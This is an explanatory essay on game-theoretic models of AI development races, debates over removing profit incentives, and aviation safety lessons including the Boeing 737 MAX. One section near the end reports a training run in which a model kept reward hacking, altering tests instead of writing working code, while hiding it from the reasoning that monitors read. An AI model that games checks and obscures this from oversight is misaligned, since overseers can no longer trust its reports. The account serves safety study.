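Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, so the results should not be read as forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend 50% of their computing on capability research, then chose the value of *κ* that produces that share. The model therefore can't confirm that prizes drive the race. It shows how strongly a prize would have to motivate developers to make them go that fast when discounting and uncounted harm can't explain their speed. If the contest were half as sensitive to speed, developers would spend 8% on research and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as sensitive, they would spend 95% and the risk would be 81%.

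Gan also runs a version in which the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe and a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The gap is 21 points, compared with 69 in the main version, and the prize explains an average of 44% of it over the two orders of removal, down from 65%. So people who accept the whole model could still disagree about what to fix first, depending on how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who thinks it is less dangerous would put more weight on making developers count the harm they do to each other.

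Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, lower than the figure in either version. Gan replies that those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and that assuming one should raise the estimates. Still, when the risk is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes the model fit, because impatience and uncounted harm would push developers past the assumed 50% even without the prize.

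The most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only add months of exposure to dangerous models, so racing developers wouldn't choose it and a common rule wouldn't require it. Many disagreements about slowing AI are about this assumption, and a model of incentives can't settle them.

Gan's common rule also serves the developers, since it maximises their joint expected earnings. It leaves out what customers would gain from having better AI sooner, which would favour a faster pace, and all that people outside the industry would lose in a catastrophe, which would favour a slower one.

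### Publishing every finding at once

In Gan's model, a common rule slows developers to the coordinated pace. They also slow to that pace if each immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. All three then work from the same knowledge and arrive together, so none can win the prize by going faster.

Publication also solves the other problem. If one of *N* developers does less research, everyone's progress slows by 1/*N* as much as if all of them had cut back. The developer therefore gains *V*/*N* from the lower hazard and loses *r*/*N* from the later arrival. Because *N* cancels, the developer accepts a delay when *V* is at least *r*, as it would under a common rule, but without being ordered to slow down.

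This result holds only if publication is complete and immediate. A developer that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, which brings back part of the contest. Research it never publishes gives it another private reason to hurry. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would have access to published findings. Publication would therefore need some limit on foreign access, which is hard to combine with publishing at all. The only catastrophe in the model is loss of control, but published findings could also help people who want to use AI to do harm. Gan treats the result as a benchmark and doesn't claim that developers would stay open without enforcement.

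Publishing safety findings, or reporting how much computing goes to safety, would not have the same effect. Neither stops a developer from getting ahead.

### More competitors

Adding firms to a race mostly makes AI companies behave worse, even though competition usually benefits customers. Gan's hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Each extra developer gives the others another rival to take the prize from and leaves each of them controlling a smaller share of the hazard. If each new developer adds its own fixed hazard instead of sharing a constant total, developers may spend less on capability research as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

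*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm has limited resources, and whatever it spends on speed it can't spend on safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

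In this model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because developers put some of them into safety. Beyond a critical number of firms, they make it more dangerous. A government that restricts computing power in an industry with only two or three serious competitors could therefore increase the risk it wants to reduce. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). She and Bueno de Mesquita, who both work at the school, also see some merit in a public developer that puts safety first.

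### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

When the number of firms rises above the critical number, they go from expecting to gain from achieving AGI to expecting that it would do them more harm than good, but they still race. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. Suppose that a safe win is worth $100 billion to the winner and that a catastrophe costs every firm $300 billion. Two firms are already racing, with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, so a third firm that stays out expects to lose $120 billion. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 45%, and its expected loss from catastrophe rises to $135 billion. But it also has a one-in-three chance of winning if the race ends safely, which is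 worth about $18 billion given the 55% chance of a safe outcome. Its overall expected loss is then about $117 billion, which is less than if it stays out, so it joins. The other two firms face the same choice. All three therefore race and expect to lose about $117 billion each, although they would lose nothing if they all stayed out.

This may explain why some leaders of AI companies warn about catastrophe while spending billions to build the technology. A sincere leader in this position would do the same, so the behaviour doesn't prove, as people often assume, that the warnings are insincere. Competition also gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would spare them a race they don't want. An established company might also want regulation because it keeps out new competitors, and we can't tell from the model which motive a particular company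 has.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives another reason developers might race even when racing has negative expected value. Suppose a developer expects its rival to deploy AGI very soon, and the chance of ruin is the same whoever deploys. If the developer deploys first, it gets the prize minus the expected cost of ruin. If it deploys second, it gets almost nothing and bears the same expected cost. Since that cost is the same either way, only the prize affects the decision. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't deter anyone, and developers end up deploying in more situations where the expected value is negative.

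The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of a developer's decision only if its rival will deploy regardless. If one developer's restraint made a catastrophe less likely, as in Gan's model, waiting would reduce the expected harm, and a worse catastrophe would give developers more reason to wait. Tan also notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found cooperation to be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. They modelled countries or companies deciding whether to start a race. Tan's players are already in one, which makes trust harder, but a rival might still stop.

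### When rivals can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote the exchange and ask what makes such coordination hard.

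In their model, two firms keep advancing a technology that might cause a disaster. Either can stop for good and keep earning money from what it has already built, but the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race always ends before the technology passes a certain level. At that level, further progress isn't worth the risk even to a firm whose rival has stopped, so a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too.

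A delay in noticing can undo this. The firm that stops first loses ground for as long as its rival keeps advancing, and it remains exposed to a disaster that the rival might cause. If the news travels slowly enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster is certain. For a simple case with a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how quickly firms have to learn that a rival has stopped. The critical detection rate is

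*ω* = *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*)

Here *r* is the firms' impatience, *α* is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* is how fast a rival's progress lowers them, and *λ* is the hazard, which must be larger than *α*. In the paper's example, *r* = 0.1, *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25 and *λ* = 1, which gives a critical rate of 1/15. Endless racing can sustain itself if the news takes longer than 15 units of time on average, but the firms always stop eventually if it arrives sooner. A greater hazard lowers the critical rate, so firms can cooperate despite slower news when the technology is more dangerous.

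Faster news can also do harm if the firms don't trust each other. A firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. When news travels fast, the firm loses little by continuing until it sees the rival stop. If both do this, neither stops. If trust is moderate, speeding up the news can at first rule out stopping together, and only later, when the news is very fast, make it worthwhile for one firm to stop first.

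*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, which drops the assumption that stopping is permanent and lets firms pause and resume whenever they like. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the most advanced firm is ahead of it. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high they keep pace with safety knowledge without any government or contract requiring it, because a leading firm would rather pause than risk losing its future profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect each other to do.

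That result is much more hopeful than Tan's, but the firms respond only to danger to their own profits. They could therefore still race to develop a technology that is very dangerous to the public if most of the harm would fall on other people. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced models until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

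Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their 2013 model learn different things from the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's. Armstrong's teams learn who is stronger, so they can judge when risking safety might help them win, and they cannot respond to each other's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is holding back and can hold back in return. A published ranking of whose model is best might therefore encourage haste, while reliable evidence that a competitor has paused a training run could help end the race.

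### Launching too early, or waiting for someone else to try

The models so far concern how fast developers build AI. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) instead study when two firms release a product whose safety they aren't sure of. Each firm can launch now, or test first and launch later. Launching reveals whether the product is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it, but only after it has done some harm. A firm that launches a safe product first keeps more than half the market afterwards.

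For example, competition can lead two firms to launch without testing even when they would do better together to test first. Suppose that a safe product earns $100 million in each period, an unsafe one costs its maker $250 million, and there is a 30% chance that the product is unsafe. Testing would reveal any fault, and because the firms use similar technology, either both products are safe or neither is. A firm that launches now has a 70% chance of earning $100 million and a 30% chance of losing $250 million, an expected loss of $5 million. But a firm that launches alone will later hold 80% of the market instead of 50%, which is worth an extra $30 million if the product is safe, or $21 million on average. Because this gain is larger than the expected loss, each firm launches without testing, whatever it expects the other to do.

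If the chance of a fault were 40%, the expected loss from launching would be $40 million and the advantage only $18 million, so both firms would test. At 35%, the loss is $22.5 million and the advantage $19.5 million. A firm would then wait if it expected its rival to wait. If it expected the rival to launch, it would launch too, both to avoid being left behind and because the two firms would share the market and therefore the loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. A credible sign that the rival will wait could prevent the race without changing the payoffs.

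In this model, firms are more likely to launch early when their technology is similar. If one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too, so both firms expect to compete later and a head start is worth more. This may be common, since many AI products are built on a few underlying AI models.

Competition can also make firms launch too late. When tests are unreliable and the products are similar, a firm can best find out whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's, so each firm would like the other to go first. One or both may then hold back even where they would earn more together by launching at once and learning from the result. A late launch therefore isn't always a sign of good conduct, and a rule that delayed every product would make this problem worse.

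Greater danger does make firms more cautious in this model, because each firm bears part of the loss from its own failures. In Tan's model, a firm suffers the disaster no matter which firm causes it, so it gains nothing by being cautious.

### Where competition makes products safer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the race models. In the paper's setup, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products with it. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Each agency can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

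A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its competitors. Firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they agreed on the level that maximised the industry's profit, because part of each firm's gain comes at the others' expense. Suppose there are three firms, *γ* = 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1 for how easily customers can replace one firm's product with another's, and the cost of accidents halves whenever the amount of safety data doubles. The formulas then imply that firms that do their own safety training will use about 29% more safety data than the amount that maximises the industry's profit.

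Three assumptions explain most of the difference from the race models:

- **Who pays for accidents.** Tsoy's firms bear the cost of the accidents they cause. In the terms of the release example, *b* is close to *h*.
- **What safety costs.** Safety training costs money but doesn't delay anything, and there is no prize for arriving first.
- **Who suffers from a failure.** One agency's accident leaves its rivals unharmed and may even send them customers. A catastrophe in Gan's model ruins everyone.

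Tsoy states that the model covers lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risk. The two kinds of model can therefore both be right about different harms, even within the same company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident but neglect the forward-looking research needed to prevent unlikely catastrophes. Its evidence for neglect is a growing number of reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports are consistent with the race models, but they can't show how much of the hurry came from rivals.

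Even for everyday accidents, Tsoy's result doesn't support more competition in every case. Firms that compete harder earn less, so each gains less from improving its product, and total spending on safety sometimes falls. The result is also weaker for the company that supplies the underlying model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google when other businesses build on their systems. In Tsoy's main version, this company doesn't pay for accidents. It gains from safety only through the fees it can charge, which don't capture the full benefit to its customers, so it may invest too little. The customers would sometimes be better off if they all paid it to do more, but each negotiates its own fee and has too little reason to pay for safety training that would also help its competitors.

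## Whether the incentives must be removed

Rewards for speed reach from the stock market down to a product manager's promotion, and competition strengthens them. Some critics conclude that developers will not build AI ethically until society takes those rewards away. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some unethical choices pay.
2. When ethics and gain conflict, developers mostly do what pays.
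3. While the gain remains, developers will find gaps in any outside mechanism, such as a law or an audit, or will weaken it.

The conclusion is that ethical development requires removal.

### Published versions of the argument

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for removing the incentives, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. As post-growth economists, they reject rising GDP as a goal for rich countries. They argue that the incentives behind AI development, which they list as competition, profit and speed, conflict with safety, ethics and sustainability, and they want all AI research and development "decoupled from the profit motive". They suggest that the leading labs could become non-profits under collective ownership, or that governments could nationalise AI development or run it jointly through a body like CERN, the European physics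 laboratory.

In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) compares companies to the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that is ordered to make as many paperclips as possible and ends up treating humans as an obstacle. Companies are similarly directed to increase profits and shareholder value, and the executives and directors who are supposed to restrain them hold stock options, so they profit from the goal they should be checking. O'Reilly argues that social and environmental aims will remain an afterthought as long as this "master objective" is in place. His example of Purdue Pharma also supports premise 3. The company successfully lobbied regulators to limit the warnings they had planned for doctors prescribing the opioid OxyContin, and by the time it was penalized, most of the damage was done.

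Premise 2 can hold even for people who are sincerely worried about AI. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, describes a senior employee at an AI start-up who thought there was a 50% risk of AI destroying the world as we know it. When asked how he could keep building it, he answered that in the meantime he got "a nice house and car". The project extends the point to governments, noting that American states compete to attract technology companies, more often by cutting regulations than by adding them. If lawmakers also gain from AI, they may not write strong rules in the first place, so developers would have no need to weaken them.

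O'Neill and colleagues and O'Reilly also argue more directly that an AI will take on the goals of the economy or company that produces it. But a company's goal differs from what it trains its model to do. A smoke alarm company seeks profit, and its alarms still detect smoke. A profit-seeking developer could likewise train a cautious model if its customers or regulators insisted on one. Whether it would do so depends on what is profitable and how effective that pressure is, so this argument also depends on the three premises.

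Both works accept some outside mechanisms. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on data centres' energy use and taxes on environmental harm. O'Reilly proposes compulsory registration of powerful models, with regular disclosure and audits. These proposals aren't necessarily inconsistent with premise 3, since a non-profit lab would use electricity too. But a writer who fully accepted that premise would expect little from an audit of a company that still pursued profit.

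### Objections to the premises

Premise 1 requires only that some unethical choices pay, which is hard to deny. Bryan and Teodoridis observe that firms give too little weight to risks to society and democracy because these risks don't bear directly on their profit. But careful choices often pay as well, as with Tsoy's travel agencies, which competition pushes to spend more on safety, so the argument at most supports removing the gains from unethical choices. O'Neill and colleagues go further and want to end the profit motive in AI development, which would also end the reward for selling a safer product than a rival's.

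The word "mostly" in premise 2 allows for exceptions, such as Anthropic's costly refusal to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose. A more serious difficulty is that the premise also supports penalties. If developers do what pays, a large enough fine will change what they do. An argument from premise 2 for removing the incentives therefore needs premise 3 to explain why fines would fail.

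The release example shows how much must be true for premise 3 to hold. In that example, the firm made a net gain of $5 million by releasing early. Suppose a law now forbids early release, with a $20 million fine and a 50% chance of catching an offender. The expected fine of $10 million is more than the gain, so the firm waits.

But the firm also has a reason to make itself harder to catch. If it could cut the chance of being caught to 10% by hiding test results or lobbying for fewer inspectors, the expected fine would fall to $2 million and early release would become profitable again, by $3 million. The firm would therefore spend up to $3 million per launch on weakening the law. This temptation exists because the original gain is still there, and premise 3 is right about that.

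The law can have gaps and still deter the firm, however. A $20 million fine is enough as long as the chance of catching an offender stays above 25%, and a $60 million fine is enough even if the chance is only 10%. Premise 3 is plausible if it means that developers will look for gaps. But it rules out every substitute only if they will always find gaps large enough to make the unethical choice profitable, and nobody has shown that.

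In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard leads profit-maximising companies to invest more in safety, although a strict one might slow the adoption of AI or drive the supplier of the underlying model out of the market. The result shows that a standard can work without removing the incentives, but only if companies obey it, as the model assumes. Premise 3 contradicts that assumption, so neither side can use such a model to settle whether the incentives must be removed.

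Premise 3 also creates a problem for removal, because someone has to enact it over the opposition of the people who would lose the gain. Those people would lose more from removal than from a fine. Ethics Unwrapped recounts that OpenAI began as a non-profit and created a for-profit subsidiary once there were millions or billions to be made. A supporter of removal can reply that once removal is complete, it needs no inspectors, because nobody has a reason to evade it. That would be an advantage over a fine, which needs enforcement for as long as the gain lasts.

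### Two meanings of removal

Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* concludes that society must either rethink the incentives around AI or wait for a crisis. Many people would agree, partly because "rethinking" incentives could mean very different things.

In a wide sense, an incentive is removed once the unethical choice, after all penalties, is no more profitable than the ethical one. The $20 million fine with a 50% chance of detection removes the incentive in this sense. Early release still brings in $100 million, but subtracting $5 million of expected harm to the firm and $10 million of expected fines leaves $85 million, which is less than waiting is worth. Making the firm pay for all the harm it causes would also count as removal, as would most other substitutes.

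The claim that ethical development requires removal then becomes nearly true by definition. If developers do what pays, they will act ethically only when the unethical choice doesn't pay. The only counterexamples are people who act against their own interest, such as a leader who waits even though it costs her firm $5 million. The claim also doesn't help in choosing a remedy, since supporters of fines and supporters of nationalisation could both accept it.

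In the strict sense, as in the release example, only taking away the original gain counts as removal. The claim is then that developers won't behave ethically while the extra $10 million is available, whatever fines or inspections they face. That might be false. In Gan's race model, a common rule made the takeoff safer than awarding the prize at random did, although Gan assumed that every developer would obey the rule. Other industries offer a better test, because real companies have had decades to look for gaps in the rules.

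### A test: commercial aviation

Airlines and aircraft makers have always been able to save money at the expense of safety, and air safety law leaves those savings in place. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that skipping an inspection saves an airline $20,000 and adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of a crash. If a crash would cost the airline $1 billion in damages, aircraft and lost customers, the added expected cost is $10,000, so the airline gains by skipping the inspection. If the crash would cost everyone, including the airline, a total of $3 billion, the expected harm is $30,000, which is more than the saving. An incentive can therefore be misaligned even when a disaster would be ruinous for the company.

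Flying has nevertheless become extraordinarily safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk of death each time a passenger boards a commercial flight anywhere in the world, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
| --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
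| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7% a year. It kept falling after the United States stopped controlling air fares in 1978, which gave American airlines a much stronger reason to cut costs.

The International Air Transport Association, which represents most of the world's large airlines, counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 2025, above the five-year averages of six and 198. Two crashes caused over 77% of the deaths (IATA, 2026). Fatal accidents have still become rarer over the longer term, falling from one for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 to one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025.

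Several mechanisms together produce this record. Regulators certify each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and each individual plane needs its own certificate. For three decades, makers of aviation software have had to supply objective evidence that it meets its requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) credits these rules with making it some of the most reliable software in any safety-critical field.

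Aviation also learns from failures that kill nobody. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on work by Chatzipanagiotis, who recommends that AI regulators copy two features of aviation's system. The first is the separation of incident reporting from legal liability, so that a person can admit a mistake without giving evidence to a plaintiff. The second is independent investigators. In the United States, airlines operate the planes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates them, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. Without this division, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

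Aviation companies remain liable for accidents, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) emphasises that the industry treats automation as a tool for which particular people and companies are accountable. A crash is also impossible to hide, because the public learns of it within hours, investigators recover the flight recorders, and everyone knows which airline flew the plane and which company built it.

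It is harder to say how much each mechanism contributes. Barnett suggests that better technology, such as collision avoidance systems, training, and the work of the FAA and the Safety Board all helped, but he and Reig Torra set out to measure the trend, not explain it. Airlines on the registry of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audit may account for some of the difference, but safer airlines may also be more willing to undergo it, and IATA has an interest in promoting its own programme.

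Airlines in every country can gain by cutting costs, yet the risk of death per boarding from 2018 to 2022 was 36.5 times as high in the least safe group of countries as in the safest. Something other than this shared incentive must explain most of the difference, whether regulation, wealth, training or airports. The comparison exaggerates the difference a little because Barnett and Reig Torra grouped the countries by their safety records.

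Someone who believes removal is necessary could object that aviation is an easy case. Pilots die in their own crashes, passengers can choose another airline, and an airline bears much more of the harm from a disaster than an AI developer might. This is true, and it means that substitutes need to do less in aviation. But airlines can still save money by skipping inspections, and safety improved for half a century without anyone eliminating that incentive. Aviation therefore refutes the general claim that no industry can be safe while companies can gain from carelessness, though it doesn't show whether the AI industry could do the same.

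### Where the mechanisms failed: the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe in March 2017. In October 2018 one belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another, belonging to Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

Both planes had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the plane's two sensors for measuring the angle at which the wings meet the air. On each flight that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, until the pilots lost control. These details come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the result of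 an 18-month investigation.

Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, and therefore to cut costs and keep to its production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The committee found that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA and its customers, and concealed the existence of MCAS from 737 MAX pilots, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

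The FAA should have caught the fault. But Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the agency had delegated part of its certification work to Boeing employees, and that its managers sometimes overruled its technical experts. The House Transportation Committee called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If so, a company could meet every requirement and still sell a model of plane that crashed twice in five months.

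Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so its harsh tone may partly reflect politics. But a 2021 agreement between Boeing and prosecutors also supports its central accusation of concealment. In that agreement, Boeing admitted responsibility for the conduct of two employees who, according to the criminal charge, had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS.

The incident system also missed a warning. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS forced down the nose of the same plane, and a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told the crew how to disable MCAS by cutting power. After landing, the captain recorded several fault messages in the maintenance log but not the remedy, so the next crew didn't know about it.

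These events are good evidence for a modest version of premise 3. Boeing still had a gain to protect, and it found a gap in one of the strictest safety systems in the world. If hurrying had earned Boeing nothing, it would have had less reason to hide MCAS, so removing the incentive might well have helped. But removing it could have helped without being necessary. The 2018–2022 period in Barnett and Reig Torra's figures includes both crashes and still has the lowest risk on record.

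The failure also led to corrections. Regulators grounded the plane, and the FAA required MCAS to use both sensors before the plane could fly again. The agency also stopped allowing Boeing to issue the certificates that declare each new MAX fit to fly. It returned part of this authority in September 2025, arguing that its inspectors would have more time to watch critical stages of assembly (FAA). In July 2026 it restored the authority for all 737 MAX and 787 planes, citing eight months of consistent production quality (FAA, 2026). The FAA therefore still delegates this work to Boeing, but it has shown that it can take the authority away.

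The punishment was weaker than the correction. In May 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper fraud-prevention programme (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, Fifth Circuit, 2026). They still dropped the criminal charge under a new deal, in which Boeing agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. The deal lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). The trial judge said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it, and an appeals court upheld his decision in March 2026 (Shepardson, Reuters).

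Civil courts can make a company pay for a disaster while the people who directed it pay little. In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. That month, Boeing's directors and officers escaped a suit over later safety problems, including the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024 (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

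The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) applies the Boeing case to AI. It argues that AI executives probably mean what they say about safety, but that shortcuts they intend to take only once can become habits when a launch date is near. It recommends binding rules with enforcement rather than the removal of profit.

### Five conditions for a substitute

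Aviation's record and the failure of the MAX suggest five conditions that a substitute has to meet:

- It changes the actual choice. An airline can't carry passengers in a plane without a certificate, but a company can publish ethical principles and launch an unsafe product on the same day.
- It binds rivals. Boeing hurried because of Airbus, and a rule for only one of them would have rewarded the other.
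- It detects breaches. A ban on hiding a dangerous design does little if the regulator never learns that the design exists.
- It acts before irreversible harm. Requiring a second sensor made later flights safer but came too late for 346 people.
- Someone independent of the gain runs it. Boeing's employees were checking a plane whose sales paid their wages.

No single mechanism has to meet all five conditions. Certification acts before a crash, and liability afterwards gives companies a reason to look for faults that the certifiers missed. The conditions come from one industry and one well-documented failure, so they work better as a checklist than as a general rule. Still, they make the case for removal in AI more precise, because its supporters need to show that no practical combination of mechanisms can meet the conditions in AI, even though aviation has mostly met them.

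### Where AI falls short of aviation

Aviation regulators can forbid a flight, and they have a fairly good idea of when to allow one. An AI regulator could be given the same power over releases but would have much more trouble judging when to use it. A plane has a known purpose and engineers can describe the conditions in which it will fly, while people use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never considered. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* points out that aviation certifiers themselves accept that their methods don't work for whole AI systems. The paper proposes applying aviation's standards to the documents that specify how an AI should behave, which is more feasible. But a complete document doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, so certifying the document might not change the decision to release.

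Binding rivals is also harder in AI. Aviation regulators can reach foreign companies by controlling access to their own airports, as the European Union did when it banned Lion Air from 2007 to 2016, but an AI model can cross a border as a download. Governments are also less willing to act. According to Just Security's article, most states are wary of regulating AI too strictly in case innovation moves elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that countries may put their own progress ahead of safety measures if they think others aren't adopting comparable ones. A proposal published by Lawfare would have an industry body regulate AI companies under federal supervision, as FINRA does for American brokers. This might bind all American developers, but the body would have no authority over foreign rivals.

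Aviation and AI perhaps differ most in how easily harm is detected. A plane crash happens at a known place and time, but the harm from AI may be spread thinly over many people, appear years later or be hard to trace to its source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety in such cases. Tracing is especially difficult when one company supplies a model and another adapts it because, as Tsoy notes, the supplier doesn't fully control what its customers do with it.

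AI also lacks aviation's compulsory investigations. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), reporting of AI incidents is mostly voluntary and inconsistent, and nobody independently checks whether the public databases are accurate or complete. But aviation's requirements are often not met either. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the reports they owed on accidents between 2019 and 2023, and only 19% in Africa. The former Soviet region had the highest completion rate, at 81%, but more accidents per flight than the world average, so completing reports is not enough to make flying safe.

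AI has one advantage in detection. Testers can run the same model through thousands of dangerous situations without hurting anyone, which is impossible with a real plane full of passengers. This would make up for some of the missing accident data if the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

Whether a mechanism can act in time depends on the scale of the harm. If a chatbot gives bad advice about a refund, its developer can correct it and compensate the customer. Aviation could learn from the 737 MAX crashes because they left the industry, its regulators and the courts intact. A catastrophe of the kind in the race models would leave nobody to apply the lesson. A mechanism to prevent harm on that scale has to work the first time, whereas aviation regulators learned what to require from decades of accidents.

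Independent oversight is difficult in both industries because the people who understand a complicated product best usually work for its maker. The FAA delegated work to Boeing despite having its own engineers and decades of experience. AI regulators start with less, because companies now control much of the basic research and data as well as the products, according to Just Security's article. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that AI companies could steer safety rules to their own advantage. A regulator that has to rely on a developer to say which tests matter and to supply the staff to run them would repeat the arrangement that failed with the MAX.

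## What would still go wrong without bad incentives

Removing rewards for haste might not be enough to keep developers from causing serious harm. In Gan's race model, a 12% chance of catastrophe remains even when speed no longer earns the prize. If the firm in the release example had nothing to gain from early release, it would finish its tests. But the tests could miss a fault, the people who approve the launch might never hear about one, and a rival could release a similar model anyway.

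### A mistake that helped nobody

When developers train a model, they score its answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A model can score well through a shortcut, such as altering a software test instead of writing software that works. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the people overseeing them a chance to notice the shortcut. Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

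To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not used in any model it offers to customers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The exact figures come from one small run and may not hold for larger models.

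Google had nothing to gain from this error. A developer wants to know when its model cheats, for commercial as well as ethical reasons. Better incentives could make such accidents rarer, because engineers without pressure to launch might have more time to check their training set-up. But they would still need to know what to look for. Penalising a model for planning to cheat sounds sensible, so a careful engineer who had never seen the result might do it on purpose.

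Comparison runs, outside reviewers and published accounts of errors are more direct remedies. Badly designed incentives could make this problem worse. If companies were fined for every mistake they disclosed, they would have a reason to keep quiet, and their competitors would repeat the mistake. Aviation avoids some of this by separating incident reports from legal liability.

### Schedule pressure at a public agency

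On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. NASA, which launched the shuttle, has no shareholders and makes no profit. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). They feared that cold would affect the O-rings, the rubber seals that stop hot gas escaping between sections of the boosters. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

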